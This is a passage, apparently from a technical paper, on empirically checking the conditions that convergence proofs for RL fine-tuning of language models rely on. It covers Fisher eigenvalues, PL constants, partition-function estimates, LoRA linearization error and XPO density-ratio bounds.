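**The Fisher spectrum.** The full Fisher matrix of an adapter with 10 million weights has $10^{14}$ entries, but a researcher can measure it along one direction at a time. Moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along a unit vector $v$ changes the policy by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\,v^\top Fv$. If a step of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00005, then $v^\top Fv$ is about 0.01, and the smallest eigenvalue is at most about that.

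Random directions are poor tests because averaging over all the eigenvalues hides the small ones. A better measure is the ratio $\|\nabla J\|/\|F^\dagger\nabla J\|$, which ignores redundant directions and gives the constant the 2024 proof effectively needs at each point in training. The 2026 algorithm has a related condition, which was checked at initialisation using 4,722 sampled starting states in the solvable problem.

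Under the PL inequality, $\mu$ is at most $\|\nabla J\|^2/(2\,\text{gap})$ at every checkpoint. The true gap to the optimal score is unknown, but the best score from any later or separate run gives a lower bound on it. Suppose a checkpoint has a gradient of length 0.01, and another run with the same reward and architecture scores 0.1 higher. Then $\mu$ is at most 0.0005. This method can refute a proposed constant but can't confirm one, because a better policy may remain undiscovered. The squared length of a noisy gradient estimate is too large on average, but the dot product of estimates from two independent batches doesn't have this bias.

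With a known reward, the closed form gives the highest score any policy could reach on each prompt, which is $\beta\log Z$. Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over reference answers estimates $Z$. This works well when $\beta$ is large, but Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, one rare answer can have 22,000 times the weight of a common one, so the estimate may need a very large sample.

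**Distance from the initial weights.** Neural tangent proofs need the network to stay close to its linear approximation, and the distance the weights move is not enough to show that it does. A direct test is to compare the trained network's outputs with $f(w_0) + \nabla f(w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$, which takes one directional derivative per output. For a low-rank adapter that adds $BA$ to a weight matrix, with $B$ starting at zero and $A$ at $A_0$, the linear approximation of the added matrix is $BA_0$. The error, $B(A-A_0)$, can be large if both matrices move far from their starting values.

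**Coverage and density ratios.** XPO's bound depends on $V_{\max}$, which is at least $\beta\,|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ for every answer. Xie and colleagues note that $V_{\max}$ can be measured in practice. If the log-probability of a 500-token answer rises by 0.2 per token relative to the reference policy, the log ratio is 100, so $V_{\max}$ is at least 10 when $\beta = 0.1$. The KL divergence that Ye and colleagues reported between two Gemma models, mentioned earlier, is a related measurement.
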